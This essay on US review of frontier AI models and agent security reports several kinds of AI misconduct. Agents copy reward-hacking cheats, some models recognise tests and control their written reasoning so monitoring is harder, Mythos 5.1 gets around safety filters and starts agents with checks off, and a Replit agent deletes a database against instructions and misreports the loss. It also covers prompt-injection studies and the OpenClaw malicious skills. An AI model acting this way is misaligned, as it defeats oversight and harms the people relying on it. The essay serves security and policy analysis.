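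The definition is so loose that a company with a model slightly weaker than GPT-5.6 cannot tell from the reported criteria whether it should submit the model. The order lets the company ask, but only a few companies were present when officials explained the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes a fear among smaller developers that customers will come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

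There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Developers could train a model to score below a published threshold, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, because the government could publish the time limits, the duties of each side and a way to challenge a decision without revealing the tests.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It argues, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The refusal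 came after the two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government did have to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises that list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, which supports the White House's statement that officials met their deadline of 1 August. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials drew these partners from confidential customer lists they had received for national security purposes. It seems that developers supply the names and the government approves them, much as CNBC's sources described. The earliest of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited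 launch, so officials were evidently clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to put a product on the market. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress analysis that the United States now has such a system in practice, though no single step created it. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, other developers had good reason to treat a government request as an order.

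The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument from a position more sceptical of regulation, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues more harshly that the government built the worst kind of licensing, in which officials act after a release and without consistent reasons.

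The text of the order supports the opposite reading. Levi and colleagues point out that it contains no penalty for companies that stay out, though they add that those companies might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that section 3 firmly rejects the kind of approval required for drugs. It also argues that a mandatory system would need the benchmark, and that the benchmark is a stronger foundation than anything in Joe Biden's 2023 AI order.

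The release of GPT-5.6 looked more like licensing than the order's text does. The government asked for a limited launch, OpenAI complied against its preference, and the broad launch followed official clearance. How much pressure officials would put on a company that refused is still unknown. But a developer considering refusal would have to weigh the fact that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic without a published standard, when the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk". The ruling did not concern the export controls, but it makes the suspicion of favouritism harder to dismiss.

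Conner objects to the procedure, not to the government having power over dangerous models, and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with disclosure and a right to go to court. Sacks objects to the restrictions themselves, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limiting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy of leading the world in AI.

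A narrow, voluntary task changed quickly, which is worrying for the model-first view. Officials had 60 days to design a review of a few models. Before they finished, the government banned one company's models and asked another to limit its launch. If the technology requires decisions sooner, a narrow start does not by itself give a regulator time to learn.

### CAISI's tests and the NSA's two roles

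The government already had a body with experience testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and also works on standards for agents. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and that many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same. The testing is all voluntary.

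Outsiders can't easily judge how good the tests are. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the government received major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for making the results public, and they left out some frontier developers. CAISI's staff have probably learned a good deal from their years of practice, but other regulators have learned less than they would have if the results were open.

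The order gives CAISI no role by name. NIST's director is one of several officials to be consulted, while the NSA's director makes the decision about each model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think these roles should be reversed. They say CAISI has the government's deepest AI expertise and offers the best hope of a cooperative relationship with developers. They argue that security agencies tend towards secrecy and central control, and have traditionally had little to do with regulating American business.

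The NSA also has two interests that can conflict. It helps defend American networks, so it has reason to want flaws found and repaired, but it also breaks into foreign systems, which is easier when flaws stay unrepaired. The agency might therefore want to use a model that finds flaws as well as assess it. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models widely. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that in August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models.

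None of this shows that the NSA has misjudged a model to suit its own purposes, but nobody outside the agency could tell if it had. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the order, argues that the public should have verifiable evidence where possible instead of having to take institutions on faith. An independent body with security clearance could check the NSA's decisions without making the tests public.

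The best argument for the NSA's role is that the agency knows more about attacking computers than a civilian standards office does. A tester who has never broken into a bank's network may not recognise that a model can do it. This expertise is a good reason to have the NSA's specialists design tests, but a weaker reason to give their director the final decision, which CAISI could make on the NSA's advice.

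### Testing a model or a whole system

Vinh Nguyen, in the second Council on Foreign Relations commentary, thinks the definition of a covered model is the hardest part of the order to carry out. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to an automated pipeline with access to real systems. Nguyen therefore wants the definition to cover the whole AI system: the models, the data that flows through them and how the owner has deployed them.

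A review that gives a model only one attempt at a task can underestimate what an attacker could do with the same weights. Suppose a model can spot a likely flaw in a program but usually fails to write a working exploit. It would score poorly in that review. An attacker could build software that runs the model a thousand times, tries each exploit on a copy of the target and feeds the error messages back to the model. If one attempt in five hundred works, the attacker should expect to succeed about twice.

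Nguyen also warns that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to do the reviews, while too narrow a definition would let dangerous abilities reach the public without evaluation. The risk of exhausting reviewers is the capacity argument for starting with models. For example, if five developers each submitted three models a year, the government would have 15 reviews to do. If a thousand companies built an agent on each of those models, reviewing every agent would mean 15,000 reviews.

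Reviewers could partly address this by testing each model with the tools that a capable attacker would give it. The review would still cover 15 models, but it would come closer to measuring what they can do in use. Developers reportedly have to submit models as close as possible to their final form, which also helps a little. Reviewers would learn little from either step about the building-supplies firm, whose agent is dangerous because it has access to a bank account, not because it has any rare skill.

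The shortage of evaluators is also a weaker argument against rules on agents' permissions than against wider testing. Finding out whether a model can attack a power grid takes a specialist, but an ordinary auditor could check whether a firm's agent needs a person's approval before it pays a new account. Governments could therefore keep their few evaluators on frontier models and still set permission rules for deployers.

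### Open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and Axios reports that it explicitly does not restrict them after release. This fits a system that relies on cooperation, since a Chinese developer has no reason to ask the US government for a review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Hoefer regards their use in the United States as a separate question of access and government purchasing.

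A closed American model may face a month's review, while a downloadable rival with similar abilities faces none. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Including open models would raise a different problem, because reviewers can't rely on safeguards that any user can remove. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the standard for approving such a model might then be impossibly high. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, so that officials have an alternative to a ban in a future crisis.

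Officials have considered other ways to deal with Chinese models, including a proposal to let US companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Like the ban that the House chairs proposed, this rule would apply to deployers.

### Patching after the review

In the first Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Matthew Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders more time, but he doubts that enough of them can use it. School districts and water treatment plants often lack basic protections, so many are in more danger from ordinary weaknesses than from any flaw that AI discovers. A criminal gang may find it cheaper to buy a stolen password than to develop an AI-driven attack.

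The government is also short of people to organise the repairs. Ferren notes that it has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially, and suspects that the Treasury got a leading role because it was one of the few departments with capacity left. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

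In July officials described the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, as a broad system of coordination. The project had shrunk by 14 August, when a CISA fact sheet, according to Faegre Drinker, presented it as a way to sort vulnerability reports and remove duplicates before passing them to an existing platform. Sorting is useful when AI produces reports in large numbers, but staff at each water plant still have to install the patches.

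Supporters of review before release can reply that poor patching is no reason to give attackers the models sooner. That is true for as long as the review delays attackers. Ferren thinks the delay may be short, because researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems.

The review also misses some dangers, because its benchmark measures only cyber abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect advances in biological research to give models dangerous skills in that field too. Under the order, a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model.

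### Rules before release and before training

A review shortly before release comes after the developer has finished training the model, and possibly after its own staff have used it for months. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that some of the most serious future risks may come from this internal deployment, which a review focused on release does not address. Their concern already has some basis, because an unreleased model was involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

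The framework may cover a small part of the gap. Axios reports that employees would have only limited access to a model during the 30-day review. This would be an unusual restriction on internal deployment, but it would apply only after the developer chose to submit the model. The restriction also gives developers a reason to submit late, since a company that relies on its newest model to write code would lose much of that help for a month.

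Some proposals would therefore start earlier. The phased path that Belfield outlined in 2024 began with risk assessments before training. The argument is that a finished model is already worth stealing, and that a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will be reluctant to shelve it. An early rule could also require the developer to improve its security before the model exists.

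The objection is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers often can't predict which abilities will emerge from a training run, so a regulator asked to approve one would mostly be judging forecasts. Rules at that stage would work better if they covered things an inspector can check, such as how the developer secures its servers, which employees can use the unfinished model, and what an agent running on it can access.

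## Experiments on whether a secure model makes a secure agent

A government that secures models first and leaves agents for later assumes that most of the benefit will carry over to agents. If a model that resists attack in a test also resists it inside a firm's payment system, rules for deployers can wait. The most thorough evidence on this comes from experiments with prompt injection, the kind of attack used in the fraudster's invoice.

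### Why agents obey the material they read

Well-built software keeps commands apart from data. If a supplier types "pay this twice" into the description of goods on an invoice, an ordinary accounting program stores the words without acting on them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, explains that agents built on language models generally lack this separation. The agent's software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the latest email into a single input, and the model has to work out from the wording which parts to obey. Training makes the model better at this but does not guarantee that it will get it right.

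Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to pick a victim. Any agent that can read private data and act for its user is at risk. The building-supplies firm's agent does both, and it has to open emails from strangers to do its job.

### Attacks tailored to one model

CAISI ran its tests in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated office, travel, messaging or banking system and plants an attack in the data. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

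CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking systems, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

Both tests used the same model and differed only in the attackers' effort. A score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist attacks once people start studying it, which for most models happens after release. The 81% figure is also out of date, because the model tested is now two years old.

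CAISI also broke its results down by the attacker's goal. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate across them was 57% on the first try and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times, but an average over such different harms can obscure the success rate for the one that matters to a given firm.

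### The competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan hosted with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several leading developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

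The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email and banking, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. At the building-supplies firm, the agent would have to pay the fraudster and then report that it had dealt with the morning's invoices as usual.

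Attackers succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 4.8%. In the two main rounds, attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in each of the 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13.

Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, but the organisers hid the models' names from competitors and shuffled their order, so it would have been hard to improve Claude's ranking by steering attacks away from it. Gray Swan sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It gave the full data to the British and American institutes, which can check the results.

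More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on a set of hard science questions and found a weak correlation of −0.31, which chance could easily produce with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, attackers did succeed less often against more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users choose a model for an agent.

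After the competition, the researchers took a sample of attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

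These rates are higher than most firms should expect. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. The researchers therefore treat the figures as an upper limit for attacks with a single chance to work. They also call for defences in the system around the model, such as limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text separate from its decisions.

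### The same model in different agents

The competition compared different models, but the premise that test results do not carry over is about one model in different settings. The clearest evidence for this comes from figures on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

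A reviewer who tested the model only on programming tasks would have reported a perfect score, even though the same model would have been highly vulnerable as an agent browsing supplier websites.

OpenAI's results differ by how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. When the instructions were in emails, web pages or files that the agent handled, the average failure rate was 3.77%. The two figures come from separate tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a firm whose agent reads outside email should care more about the 3.77%.

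Software around a model can also make up for its weaknesses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of browser tests when the model had no added protection. Anthropic's products add one layer of software that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. With both switched on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Without them, attacks succeeded less often against the smaller Sonnet 5 (0.93%) than against Opus 5, so a buyer who chose the more capable model for its safety would have picked the wrong one for this job.

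The developer supplies the protective layers, which slightly supports the model-first view because a government could ask the same few companies to provide them. But the layers are part of products, so a deployer that connects the bare model to its own software may not have them.

### A thousand attempts on one agent

A success rate of 0.5% looks reassuring until an agent has read a few thousand emails. Suppose that each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of making the building-supplies firm's agent pay a fraudster, and that every attempt is independent of the others. The chance that one email fails is 0.995. The chance that all of 1,000 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.7%. At least one therefore succeeds with a probability of

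1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

If a new model is ten times better, each email has a 0.05% chance of succeeding. For a firm that receives 1,000 such emails, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. This is a large improvement, but it disappears if the fraudster sends 10,000 emails, which costs almost nothing.

Now suppose the firm removes the agent's permission to pay anyone. The hidden instructions take over the agent just as often, but the payment system refuses every transfer the agent requests, so the chance of a fraudulent payment by the agent is zero. The agent could still forward private emails. A clerk also now has to make the payments, which removes much of the reason for having the agent.

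A compromise is to let the agent prepare payments and have a clerk approve any payment to a new account. If the clerk approves one in 20 fraudulent payments, each email's chance of success falls from 0.5% to 0.025%.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one fraudulent payment in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original model, agent pays freely | 99.3% |
| Model ten times better, agent pays freely | 39% |
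| Original model, clerk approves new accounts | 22% |
| Model ten times better, clerk approves new accounts | 2.5% |
| Either model, no permission to pay | 0% |

The clerk's error rate is an assumption, and a tired clerk with 200 approvals a day might do much worse. But even a fairly careless check helps more in this example than a tenfold better model, and using both works far better than either alone. Official advice is for deployers to limit permissions, for much the same reason.

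Real attempts are not independent, however. A thousand copies of one email are closer to a single attempt, because wording that fails or works on a model once will probably do so again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The average rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore combines many useless attacks with a few very effective ones.

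Measured success rates therefore climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, with stronger attacks, in which a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those two rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

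Other differences favour the attacker. An attacker who sees one email fail can write a better one, and successes in the competition kept growing roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. Dziemian (2026), the lead researcher, notes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an agent may process thousands of outside items a day. But few of those will be attacks, and a firm that spots the first fraudulent payment can stop the rest. The 99.3% figure shows how small risks add up, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular firm.

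### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can lead one another to misbehave even without the attacker that prompt injection requires, and tests of a single agent will miss this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round.

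Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could not pass. Its instructions were to report a task it couldn't complete and not to tailor its code to the tests. An agent cheated if it tailored its code anyway, for example by writing code to return the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

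Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

The presence of other agents was not the only cause of cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Many real workplaces handle automated checks this way, so a deployer could include the same statement in an agent's instructions without knowing that it would affect the agent's honesty.

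Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well before the system had accepted the cheat, when 20% of agents still cheated, but poorly afterwards, when 82% did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the record, because agents near each other may have cheated for some shared reason. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

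An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7% and missed the 94% rate. Vaid concludes that tests of frontier models should let agents see each other's graded work. A government reviewer could do this by running many copies of a model together, without inspecting any deployers. The reviewer would find it harder to reproduce the mixtures of models, records and instructions that companies use.

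One result supports the model-first view. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Good training can evidently keep a model from copying cheats it sees, at least on this task. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so knowing who developed a model isn't enough to tell whether it will resist copying them.

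Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread without being planted. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents checked the fakes and complained about them. METR (2026) found that some of OpenAI's agents joined the July break-in at Hugging Face after coming across an unsanctioned message board.

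People can exploit the same gap between the safety of one agent and the safety of many. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each request could pass a safety check that the whole plan would have failed. The foundation argues more generally that a system is not necessarily safe just because each of its parts is. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of the company's models, wrote that very little is known about how agents behave together.

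### Models that recognise a test

Test results carry over even less well if a model can tell it is being tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an Anthropic report of March 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated during BrowseComp, a test of web research. A model may just as easily recognise a test that uses a staged inbox with an invented company and one oddly worded invoice. It might then refuse the hidden instruction in the test but follow a similar one in real use.

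A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. If its behaviour does change, the change could make it look worse rather than better. For example, it might take more risks because it believes that nothing is real. Either way, the evaluator has measured how the model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested, a condition that will not hold at the building-supplies firm.

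Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this method may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI raised a similar concern about GPT-6 Astra and wants auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

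Monitoring models in use can catch behavior that tests miss. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with those checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic could see them because it both developed and deployed the model. To catch similar cases, a small firm would need to keep logs and have someone read them.

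### The case for improving the model anyway

Supporters of the model-first view can reply that most agents run on three model families, so better models lower the risk almost everywhere at once. The building-supplies firm will probably get the new model even if it never tightens its agent's permissions.

Newer models do resist attacks better. Anthropic's system card reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

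Progress has been uneven across developers, though. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Test conditions differed somewhat between companies, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that wide. A government that wanted every agent to benefit would have to bring the other developers up to Anthropic's level, and it could not do the same for agents built on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

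Scores also go out of date. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September figure of 4.8% was for the same model, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Most of the increase probably came from the harder test, which is closer to what the model will face as attackers learn.

Relying on a few models also has a drawback, because a new attack on one of them can work everywhere that model is used. An email that gets past the model's defenses at the building-supplies firm may do the same at thousands of other firms at once. How much each firm loses then depends on what its agent has permission to do.

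The reply is a good reason to include resistance to prompt injection in any review of models. The benchmark for the review under the June executive order covers how well a model can attack other systems, not how well it resists prompt injection. A model could pass without anyone in government checking how easily a stranger could take control of it by sending an email.

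## OpenClaw and the agents already in use

A model's weakness to hidden instructions matters only where people use agents. Supporters of the deployment view say people have already adopted agents faster than governments can write rules. OpenClaw, a free agent that became famous in January 2026, is a good test of that claim because anyone could install it without asking permission.

### A free agent with its owner's passwords

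Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software in November 2025 and renamed it twice in January, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. It runs on the user's computer, and the user gives it instructions through a messaging app. The user chooses which model it uses, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenClaw therefore supplies the software around the model that the building-supplies firm had to put together itself.

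Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists what OpenClaw can do for its owner, including browsing the web, shopping, reading and writing files, and sending emails. It can do these things only if the owner connects the relevant accounts. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said the basic tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that people who can't run a command line should not use the agent.

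OpenClaw spread quickly, though nobody knows exactly how far. It got 85,000 stars in about a week on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and had 247,000 by 2 March. A star is a bookmark, so it doesn't show that anyone installed the software. Security companies looked for running copies that anyone on the internet could reach. João Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. By August, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, was citing reports of more than 500,000.

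Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products. They are a poor measure of the total number of users, because a careful user's copy would not show up in a scan and one person can run several copies. But they show that tens of thousands of people had left an agent open to strangers within three months of its first release.

### The flaw disclosed in February

In late January, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found that a malicious website could steal a user's authentication token, the digital key OpenClaw uses to verify that a command comes from its owner. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes it as a one-click attack. Once the victim followed a link, the attacker obtained the token and could then control OpenClaw and run code on the victim's machine.

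A more secure model would not have prevented this, because the attacker did not have to trick the model. The flaw was in OpenClaw's code, so OpenClaw's author was best placed to prevent it. The developers fixed it quickly, in a version released shortly before SecurityWeek made the flaw public on 3 February.

Users still had to install the new version. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the copies it observed to be vulnerable. It also linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, though this doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw. Users had left these copies open to the internet, which Cruz found was easy to do by accident. Safer default settings would therefore have protected many of them.

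*ASTELD* counts over 100 security advisories in the five months after OpenClaw became popular, with nine new entries in four days in March. Popular projects attract many researchers, so part of that total reflects closer scrutiny. A government review of the models that OpenClaw runs on would not have examined the code that contained these flaws.

### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder containing a page of plain-language instructions that the agent follows to do a job, such as tracking a share price. Some skills also include scripts. People share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub.

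At the end of January, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi (2026) attributes 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The campaign disguised its skills as tools such as YouTube video summarisers and cryptocurrency wallet trackers. Each had a professional-looking page with a "prerequisites" section, which contained instructions to download a program or paste a command into the terminal. Anyone who followed them installed software that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency.

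A few others were more subtle. One was presented as a weather tool and sent the file containing the agent's credentials to an outside address. Two searched a betting market as promised, but a line hidden among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search.

| Date in 2026 | Skills checked | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
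| Around 1 February (Koi) | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| 16 February (Koi) | over 10,700 | 824 | about 8% |
| 20 April (*From Instructions to Exploits*) | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The April figure comes from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which reports a manual review of 2,473 skills that an automated tool had flagged as suspicious. Koi used a different method, so the fall from 12% to under 1% is only approximate. It probably reflects both the removal of malicious skills and the addition of many ordinary ones. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub, all labelled as malicious or suspicious.

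The marketplace had the best chance of stopping the campaign. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have made the campaign much slower, and checking publishers' identities would have made it riskier for the criminals.

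Steinberger responded by adding a button for reporting skills to ClawHub, which now hides any skill that more than three people report. That helps, but four accounts, each only a week old, could presumably also hide an honest competitor's skill. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, the developers acknowledged they could not review so many submissions in time, which left users to check skills themselves.

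Users had little information for judging whether a skill was safe. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the 65,175 skills listed in June and found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. The ClawHavoc attackers had also inflated download counts and ratings, so a skill that looked popular could still be dangerous.

The model's developer could have helped in some cases. In the main campaign, users installed the malware themselves, so the model could have done little except perhaps warn them. Some skills instructed the agent itself to steal passwords, and a model that resists hidden instructions might have refused. But users can also run OpenClaw on an open-weight model, whose developer cannot improve copies that people have already downloaded.

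### Why scanners do not settle the problem

By November, ClawHub was checking skills with three automated scanners: NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a tool from the Chinese company Tencent, and one of its own. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that SkillSpector advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills analysed, so either almost half the marketplace is unsafe or most of these warnings are false alarms.

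The second explanation is much more likely. *From Instructions to Exploits* tested SkillSpector on 234 skills, half of them malicious. Averaged over five models, it caught 88% of the malicious skills but also flagged about half of the harmless ones, for a precision of 63%. If 100 out of 10,000 skills were malicious, which is close to the share found in April, SkillSpector would catch 88 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms at those rates. A warning would be correct less than 2% of the time, and users would soon learn to ignore warnings.

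Scanners that raise fewer false alarms can miss many risky skills. Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills by hand and compared their judgments with those of three scanners that ClawHub used at the time. The scanner with the fewest false alarms found only 22% of the skills that the labelers thought deserved a warning, and the most sensitive one found 61%. The labelers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged. They counted skills that handled money or private data carelessly as well as malicious ones, and the study covered only skills whose files could be matched exactly. Even with these limits, the results suggest that passing a scan is a poor basis for telling users that a skill is safe.

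### Agents that deleted their owners' data

An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that wiped the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the loss was permanent. Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would keep development and live databases separate.

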